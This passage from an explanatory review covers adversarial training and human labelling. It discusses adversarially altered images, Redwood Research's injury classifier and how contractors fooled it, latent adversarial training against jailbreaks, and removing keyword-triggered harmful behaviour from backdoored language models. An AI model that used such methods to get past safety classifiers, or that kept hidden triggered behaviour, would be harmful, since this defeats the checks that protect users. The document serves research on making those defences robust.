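Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. All the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. The researchers counted an altered digit as having a new label if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label other than the original. The table shows how often that happened.

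| Change allowed | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | not reported |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 of the brightness range | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 of the brightness range | 37% | 88% |

In the first row, changing about 26 of a digit's 784 pixels was typically enough. The last row shows that the program missed most of the possible changes. A person with an image editor could nearly always turn one digit into another at a limit of 0.4.

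Robust networks were worse than ordinary ones at detecting these changes. On the digits with new labels at a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network matched people's labels 33% of the time. A network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained at the same limit never matched them, although there were only about 20 such digits.

Another network was mathematically proven to keep giving the correct original label for at least 87% of test digits, whatever change of up to 0.4 was made to them. The proof is sound, but it uses the original label as the correct one even after a digit is changed. On the 100 digits that the program altered at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and the label that people gave 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

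Tramèr and colleagues show that a fixed limit on the size of changes can't rule out both kinds of error. In one of their examples, an overall change of 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. A network trained with a limit below 19 may still fail on harmless changes of that size, but one trained with a limit of 19 or more is trained to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

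A measure of distance would avoid this problem if it always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. But the researchers prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task. Anyone who had one could classify every picture perfectly with just one labelled example of each class, by giving each picture the label of the nearest example.

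The limits in the digit experiments are about ten times the usual 8/255, so the results don't apply directly to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and note that some researchers have tried to train networks at 32/255. The 7.3% of invalid images at 8/255 suggests the problem begins well below those levels. Even networks trained at limits under 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the relabelled digits.

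### Attacks that change what people see

If people could be fooled as easily as networks, asking them to check the labels wouldn't help much. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this by showing 38 people each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that interrupted their processing of it. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers calculated the attacks on ten networks, with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The attacks changed pixel values by up to 32/255, enough to be visible.

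People made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on photographs to which the same change had been added upside down, so the attack did more than add noise. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". They chose the attack's target more than half the time. But Elsayed and colleagues say that the changes generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

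Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment, with errors increasing by 4 to 9 percentage points. When they repeated the cat-and-dog task with 50 other people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the upside-down version.

Their main experiments used much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and again had no time limit. In one of them, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, the attack might push one version of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, they chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network that the researchers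 hadn't used to make the attack chose that version 85.3% of the time.

Adversarial changes affected people more as the changes got larger, but this hardly matters for ordinary labelling. People made few errors even with changes of 16/255 when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them directly what a single altered picture showed.

Attacks calculated on robust networks affect people far more than attacks calculated on ordinary ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine kinds of animal. When an attack on a robust network made an overall change of 30 to a picture, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of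 the same size calculated on an ordinary network had almost no effect.

Gaziv and colleagues found that longer viewing made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Changes to an image had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected a similar robust network. The attack also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, with people choosing the target class 55% of the time.

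These people may not have been fooled. If an attack adds a recognisable bird to a picture of a dog, "bird" may be the right label, and the picture is then an invalid adversarial example. The correct label for an everyday picture is more or less what careful people say it is, so people can hardly all be wrong once they have had time to look. Judging an AI's plans is very different, because a plan can be harmful even if everyone who studies it approves.

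### Guessing the machine's answer

People may also be able to guess how a network labels an adversarial image without being misled by the image themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the label. In the first of eight experiments, the pictures were 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. People chose between the network's label and a random label from another picture, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to machines' mistakes.

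In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement in the other experiments.

| Pictures | Choices offered | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 10% | 2% |
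| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people matched the network's labels more often than chance. In the version with 48 labels, 88% of people did, but matching the network on just two of the 48 pictures could be enough to count. The average person matched it on about five pictures, and nobody matched it on half.

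Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels that obviously didn't fit. To test this, they showed people ten of the abstract patterns, each with four labels for things that shared the same visible feature. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, just above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had chosen from a thousand labels with more than 99% confidence.

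People can sometimes see what misled a network, especially when given a short list of possible mistakes. This could help people who search for failures by hand. It is much less useful for the classic attack, which makes faint changes to every pixel. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image.

### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training gives networks a humanlike idea of each class, as the attacks on robust networks that changed people's answers might suggest. They looked for pictures on which robust networks disagree. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two at a time, and chose two classes, such as lion and garbage truck. A search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator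 until one network confidently assigned the picture to the first class and the other confidently assigned it to the second.

This gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people chose between the two classes with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. The majority answer among the other judges predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on which network's pictures the researchers counted. The networks predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance.

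The comparison is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the average score for the four had to be 50%. The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them. The individual scores show only that none of the four was much more humanlike than the others.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that Reznik and colleagues hadn't used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks had learned something about how people classify these pictures, but still clearly differed from people.

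People labelled the pictures quite consistently, even though many don't look natural, which is fairly encouraging for the proposal to label strange cases. If two networks confidently disagree about a picture and people agree on the answer, at least one network is wrong and developers have a label to correct it with. Reznik and colleagues didn't train networks on these labels, so it isn't clear how much that would help. The method also misses any mistake that both networks make.

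### What checking costs

The same experiment shows that simple picture labels cost little. Reznik and colleagues paid people $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $4 per session. Sixty people provided 10,080 judgments, so each judgment cost about 2.4 cents, and a picture with ten judges cost about 24 cents. These figures leave out fees and the four people whose answers the researchers rejected for lack of effort.

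At that rate, three labels for each of the five million altered images in a hundred passes through CIFAR-10 would cost about $360,000. Labelling the 500 million training examples of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network the same way would cost about $36 million. Developers would have to pay again for every new training run, though they could still afford to check a sample.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) introduced *SCOOTER*, a system for testing altered images on people, and recommend similar pay of about £9 an hour for an 18-minute session. They collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people, who judged whether pictures looked modified. People noticed the editing in all six kinds of attack tested, although attack designers usually want the pictures to look natural. These ratings are little guide to how well people label the pictures, because a picture can look edited and still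 plainly show a cat.

Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o could do some of the first screening, because it consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks. Such a model may itself need checking, since the earlier GPT-4 did much worse than people on the CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a robust network.

### Checking altered text

Text is harder to check than images because a one-word change, such as adding "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Limiting the number of changed words therefore doesn't guarantee that the label is still correct. Each check also takes longer, since a person has to read a passage instead of glancing at a picture.

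*EST-PRM* (2026) tested attacks on models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The attacks rewrote solutions in ways meant to preserve their correctness, such as adding unnecessary steps. Three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing independently checked 500 of the rewritten solutions, without knowing which attack had produced each one or how the models had scored it. If each check took five minutes, the three researchers would have spent 125 hours in total.

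The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82. Alpha is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so they disagreed 18% as much as chance would predict. Among the solutions with added steps, 99.2% kept the same final answer, but only 96.4% still had valid reasoning. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and removed invalid solutions, which left 4,687 of the original 5,000.

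*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tests whether people can still answer questions about a passage after it has been altered. Two people read the altered passage and mark the shortest phrase that answers a question, or leave the answer blank if they think the passage no longer contains one. The researchers compare their answers with the original answer. If only one person is right, a third decides whether the question is still answerable.

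Both tasks have definite answers, which makes high agreement easier. People are likely to disagree more about labels that depend on interpretation, such as whether a vague passage describes an injury. An automatic search for a model's mistakes can increase this disagreement by finding borderline passages.

### What wrong labels do to training

Random mistakes in labels often do limited damage, as Lee and colleagues found with hard CIFAR-10 images. They can do more damage when a network trains until it has memorised them, as in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images.

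Errors in inherited labels are systematic, because the attack searches for images with high loss and a wrong label can raise the loss. Suppose PGD turns a horse into something that looks like a dog, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and "horse" a probability of 0.03. The loss is about 3.5 with the inherited label "horse", but would be 0.05 with the label "dog". The attack therefore selects this image over many correctly labelled ones, and training on it pushes the network away from the answer people would give.

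This problem should grow as networks become more humanlike, because fooling them more often requires changing what people see in the image. Bartoldson and colleagues report an example from training in which the ten-step attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog. They didn't count how many training images were invalid.

In the digit experiments, as Tramèr and colleagues raised the limit in training, the networks became more robust in the usual sense but agreed less often with people about digits that had really changed. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack reduced the problem, because the networks could no longer rely on accidental regularities in how the digits were drawn and centred. With large limits, though, these networks still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

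Taking a majority vote among several judges is the simplest way to correct careless mistakes, but it amplifies a bias they share. Suppose the only influence on people's choices is an attack that gives each person a 52% chance of choosing its target. A majority of three chooses the target 53% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 about 90% of the time.

Developers can also record the judges' disagreement in the label. If seven of ten judges see a dog and three see a horse, a graded label gives "dog" 0.7 and "horse" 0.3. The average loss against these votes is lowest, at about 0.61, when the network gives the same probabilities. If the network gives "dog" 99% and "horse" 1%, the average loss is 1.39. With a single label of "dog", the loss would keep falling as the network became more confident in "dog". The softer labels that Lee and colleagues used for hard images also raised robust accuracy,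 though those labels were based on how hard each image was for a network, not on people's votes.

The other common remedy, which *EST-PRM* uses, is to discard unclear cases. Bartoldson and colleagues removed invalid images from their test results and suggest removing them from training too. This makes sense for altered photographs, because the model can still learn from the original image. A strange case collected on purpose may have no original, and if developers discard it because the judges disagree, the model learns nothing about it. They could instead keep it as an example of when the model should refuse to answer or ask a person.

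## What adversarial training has achieved in language systems

The closest test of the proposal to label strange cases is a project on descriptions of injuries that Redwood Research published in 2022, following a suggestion by Christiano. People wrote difficult cases, straying as far from the existing data as they liked, and other people labelled them. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* presents the project as an experiment on whether an AI will grasp the boundaries of a category after a few examples, after millions, or never, which researchers had mostly treated as a philosophical question.

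### The injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues built a system to continue stories without introducing injuries. Given three sentences of fan fiction, a language model generated a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried again, up to 100 times.

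An injury counted whether it was stated or implied, and whether it happened to a person or an animal. Worsening an existing injury also counted. The choice of injury as the subject was arbitrary. The researchers wanted a rule that ordinary people could apply but no program could check. They had in mind a developer who can pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that a system produces in use.

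They first trained the classifier on ordinary story passages, then added adversarial examples in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but that the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of being so. In the second, the language model GPT-3 reworded these passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still accepted. In the third, contractors edited existing passages with a software tool that suggested changes. Ziegler and colleagues report these amounts of training data:

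| Source | Passages | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Reworded by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Edited with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Each time the researchers added adversarial examples, they removed the same number of ordinary passages, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

Labellers could mark a passage "injurious", "not injurious" or "unsure", and the researchers treated "unsure" as injurious in training. Writers were supposed to submit only passages they thought injurious, but labellers marked fewer than half of the handwritten ones that way. Early in the third round, labellers marked 40% of the edited passages "injurious", 30% "unsure" and 30% "not injurious". After the researchers gave the writers feedback, the figures were 70%, 20% and 10%.

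Labellers had to review the reworded passages. If each passage had kept the "injurious" label given by the original's writer, almost four-fifths of those labels would have differed from the labellers' verdict.

### Failures on ordinary text

The researchers chose the strictest threshold they found that hardly affected the quality of the stories. The system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. It therefore discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the language model could always propose another. People comparing filtered sentences with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered ones a little over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

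To measure reliability, the researchers collected 100,033 new passages. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The classifier without adversarial training and the classifier with all three rounds of it each missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages.

To turn these misses into a failure rate for the whole system, Ziegler and colleagues weighted each accepted continuation by one divided by its story's acceptance rate. If the classifier accepts only one in 50 continuations of a story, a test with a single continuation per story will rarely include an accepted one, but the real system keeps generating continuations until the classifier accepts one. An accepted continuation of that story therefore gets a weight of 50, compared with 1 for a story whose continuations are all accepted.

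| System | Sentences with an injury | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.4% | not reported |
| Filter without adversarial training | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| Filter with adversarial training | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

The filter made injuries roughly a thousand times rarer, but nearly all of that reduction came from ordinary training and the strict threshold. With only two or three misses per classifier, the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate. The misses do show a slight hint of improvement. One of the ordinary classifier's misses clearly mentioned a death, whereas both of the final classifier's were debatable, such as a remark that somebody hadn't looked well the last time the speaker saw him.

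### How much longer attackers needed

At a failure rate of 0.003%, people would have to label about 33,000 random passages to find one failure. A contractor who was deliberately looking for one needed only minutes. Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time per successful example (95% intervals in brackets):

| | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor using the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
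| Contractor working without it | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training about doubled the work needed to fool the classifier. Training on the handwritten and reworded passages alone already slowed down contractors who used the tool, so part of the protection extended to a kind of attack the classifier had not been trained on. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions. The passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that training had missed, like KataGo's weakness to the gift attack.

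Still, doubling the time is a modest gain. A contractor with the tool took 26 minutes to fool the trained classifier, only slightly longer than a contractor without it took to fool the untrained one, so fairly simple software cancelled most of the benefit of three rounds of training. Ten more doublings would raise 26 minutes to about 440 hours, but the project provides no evidence that later doublings would be as easy to achieve as the first.

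The examples did become milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten passages per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and the passages that fooled later classifiers tended to score lower. The most severe passage in the sample for the classifier without adversarial training revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the most severe for the final classifier only implied that a character's father was dead.

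### Redwood's later verdict

In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* concluded that the project "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, would never produce an injury. It also expressed regret for the positive tone of the original announcement. One of the researchers had used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

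A follow-up test suggested that the classifier had learned surprisingly little from the adversarial examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-edited passages as harmless, although people had labelled most passages of this kind injurious. It could resist some attacks only because the strict threshold rejected passages it rated even slightly likely to be injurious. Redwood Research attributes this to a model that was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples written or edited by people. The classifier had 304 million adjustable values, far fewer than current language models, so its failure is weak evidence about Christiano's forecast for large networks with plenty of data.

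The instructions to the contractors were another problem. Each passage had to involve an injury but get the lowest possible score from the classifier, and the easiest way to achieve this was to make the injury vague. Most of the examples were therefore borderline. In one, a character only hints that somebody's throat was cut the day before. Labellers found such passages hard to judge, and training on them did not teach the classifier to reject passages about exploding eyes. Redwood's researchers now think they should have rewarded contractors for describing more severe injuries.

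They also updated the model only once during the third round, so contractors could keep using the same trick. This resembles training on a fixed stock of examples. The classifier may have learned to flag passages written in the contractors' style. Much of the measured doubling could then come from better recognition of that style rather than better recognition of injuries. Frequent retraining might have prevented this, because contractors would have had to write passages that looked more like ordinary stories.

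Redwood's last explanation is that the classifier's task allowed it to fail just by not understanding a passage, whereas the disasters that worry Redwood most, such as an AI hacking the data centre that runs it, require great skill. Redwood argues that an AI with the right incentives should find these disasters easy to avoid, since it only has to refrain from a complicated plan. This is plausible for a system that already has those incentives, but Yudkowsky doubted that labelled examples could instil them.

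Redwood didn't consider the project a negative result, since better choices might have produced a better classifier. At the project's rate of 26 minutes each, finding 50,000 successful adversarial examples, the number of training images in CIFAR-10, would take one person almost 11 years of full-time work, not including labelling. For images, PGD can generate that many automatically in every pass through the training data.

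### Disturbing a model's internal activity

One way to avoid this work is latent adversarial training, which alters the numbers inside the model instead of the text. A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, which each layer passes on to the next. PGD can't adjust a word slightly, because there is nothing halfway between "hand" and "hat", but it can adjust these numbers.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treat the network as two parts. The early layers, f, turn an input x into internal activity, and the later layers, g, turn that activity into an output. The objective is

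min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

where δ must stay within a chosen limit. This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues with one difference, which is that the attacker adds δ to the internal activity instead of the input. The text x never changes, so it keeps its label y and nobody has to write or check a new passage.

Casper and colleagues reason that a failure may be hard to trigger with text but easy to trigger by disturbing the model's internal activity, because that activity represents concepts more compactly than words do. For example, there are thousands of ways to write that a man has lost a hand, but a model may represent them all similarly. Training against one internal disturbance might then protect against many passages that nobody has thought of. The purpose is to prevent failures on such passages, not to stop somebody from tampering with the inside of the model.

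Labels can still be wrong, because a large enough disturbance could give a harmless passage the internal activity of a harmful one, and training would still use the label "harmless". These errors are harder to notice than in photographs. People can see that a cat has become a dog, but they can't easily read the list of numbers that represents disturbed activity. Some disturbances also produce activity that no real input could cause, so training may include cases that can't occur.

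Casper and colleagues tried the method on Redwood's data with the same type of classifier, disturbing the third of its 24 layers. They trained many versions with different limits and plotted each version's performance on ordinary passages against its performance on Redwood's human-written attacks. They measured the area under the curve formed by the best trade-offs. The method improved this area by only 1.1% more than a simpler one that disturbs just the numbers first assigned to each word.

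On ImageNet, the advantage over ordinary adversarial training was 68%, measured on 18 kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training. The advantage was this large partly because ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the network *more* vulnerable to those attacks, although Kaufmann and colleagues had found that it could help against the same collection.

The method was also less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and took more effort to set up. Results depended heavily on which layer the researchers disturbed, and they had no principled way to limit the size of the disturbance, since a change of a given size in internal activity has no obvious meaning. Random disturbances are simpler but usually gave a worse trade-off, though *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) builds a defence on them. The defence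 applies random disturbances to selected layers for just 20 training steps, then blends the result with the original model to preserve its abilities.

### Aiming the disturbance at harmful answers

Casper and colleagues looked for any disturbance that made the correct output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, looked for disturbances that would cause a particular failure. Each of their training examples consisted of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, all written by language models. They used PGD to search for the internal change that made the harmful answer most likely, then trained the model to refuse despite that change. They also trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

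The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion adjustable values. The researchers tested it with six kinds of attack. The simplest was to make the harmful request directly.

| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate of the attacks | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Success rate of the best attack | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
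| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Score on a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Relative computation for the extra training | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Refusal training without disturbances raised the success rate of one of the six attacks from 8.9% to 14.3%. With disturbances, the rate fell to 3.3%. The knowledge test score also fell, by 2.5 percentage points, while wrongly refused requests hardly increased. The version in the last column also disturbed the numbers assigned to each word, so disturbing the deeper layers may not explain all of the improvement.

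These success rates may be too high, because another language model classified which attacks had worked. Sheshadri and colleagues checked its labels by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks labelled successful had actually failed. Even an automatic test of a defence therefore depends on reliable labels.

On an older model, Llama 2 7B, they compared their method with one that searches for new attack texts throughout training, the nearest equivalent in language to the training loop of Mądry and colleagues. Compared with plain refusal training, the search used 6,558 times as much computation and training with internal disturbances used nine times as much. Training with internal disturbances did at least as well as the search on all but one measure. It also led to fewer mistaken refusals, with the model refusing 3.8% of harmless requests, compared with 6.2% for the model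 trained on attack texts and 2.4% for the original model.

Another of their experiments bears directly on edge cases that nobody has found. Other researchers had trained five language models to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour without using the keywords, as developers would have to do if they didn't know what triggered a failure. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for one of the five models:

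| Training | Score without the keyword | Score with the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | −7.0 |
| Ordinary training on preferred answers | 4.1 | −1.3 |
| The same with internal disturbances | 3.9 | 2.8 |

The training protected the model against a kind of input it hadn't been trained on, and the proposal to label strange cases depends on protection extending in this way. However, the researchers knew roughly what the harmful answers would look like, and used other harmful text to aim the disturbance. Developers who can't describe a failure in advance would not have this help. Adversarial training can also hide an unwanted behaviour instead of removing it, and Casper and colleagues found settings in which it entrenched one.

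Sheshadri and colleagues could still find prompts by hand that got past their best-defended model, although they describe this as relatively difficult. They also found the method hard to tune.

### Whether larger models gain more

All the language models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to make far fewer mistakes about injuries, because many of the failures came from not understanding the text. But they thought developers would still be in much the same position, since even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand.

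Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier results in which larger models resisted some attacks better than smaller models did, and other attacks worse. Their own experiments can't isolate the effect of size, because the two models they used, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, are nearly the same size and differ in many other respects. Nobody has the equivalent for language models of the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.

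### Classifiers for deployed assistants

AI companies use classifiers like Redwood's to stop people from misusing their models, for example for cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve these classifiers. The reason given was that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

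This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and to improve its alignment.

The pause is good evidence that misuse classifiers remained a practical obstacle four years after Redwood's project, even at a company with far more money and much larger models. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training itself, because a classifier can fall short of a company's standard either because it misses too much or because the standard has risen. A filter that lets through one harmful request in a thousand may be tolerable when the model's answer would add little to what a textbook says, but not when the answer would make a serious attack possible.

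A deployed assistant also can't rely on the strict threshold that gave Redwood most of its reliability. Redwood's system could discard a quarter of harmless sentences because it could write new ones. People would soon stop using an assistant that refused a quarter of their harmless requests, and even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 mistaken refusals per million harmless requests. Developers therefore need a classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones much more accurately, so they depend more on what it has learned from its examples.

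Besides using classifiers, Anthropic limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson. It has also given outside evaluators, including the AI testing organisation METR, access to its models similar to what its employees have. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risk of misuse depends on both the safeguards developers build and how they test them.
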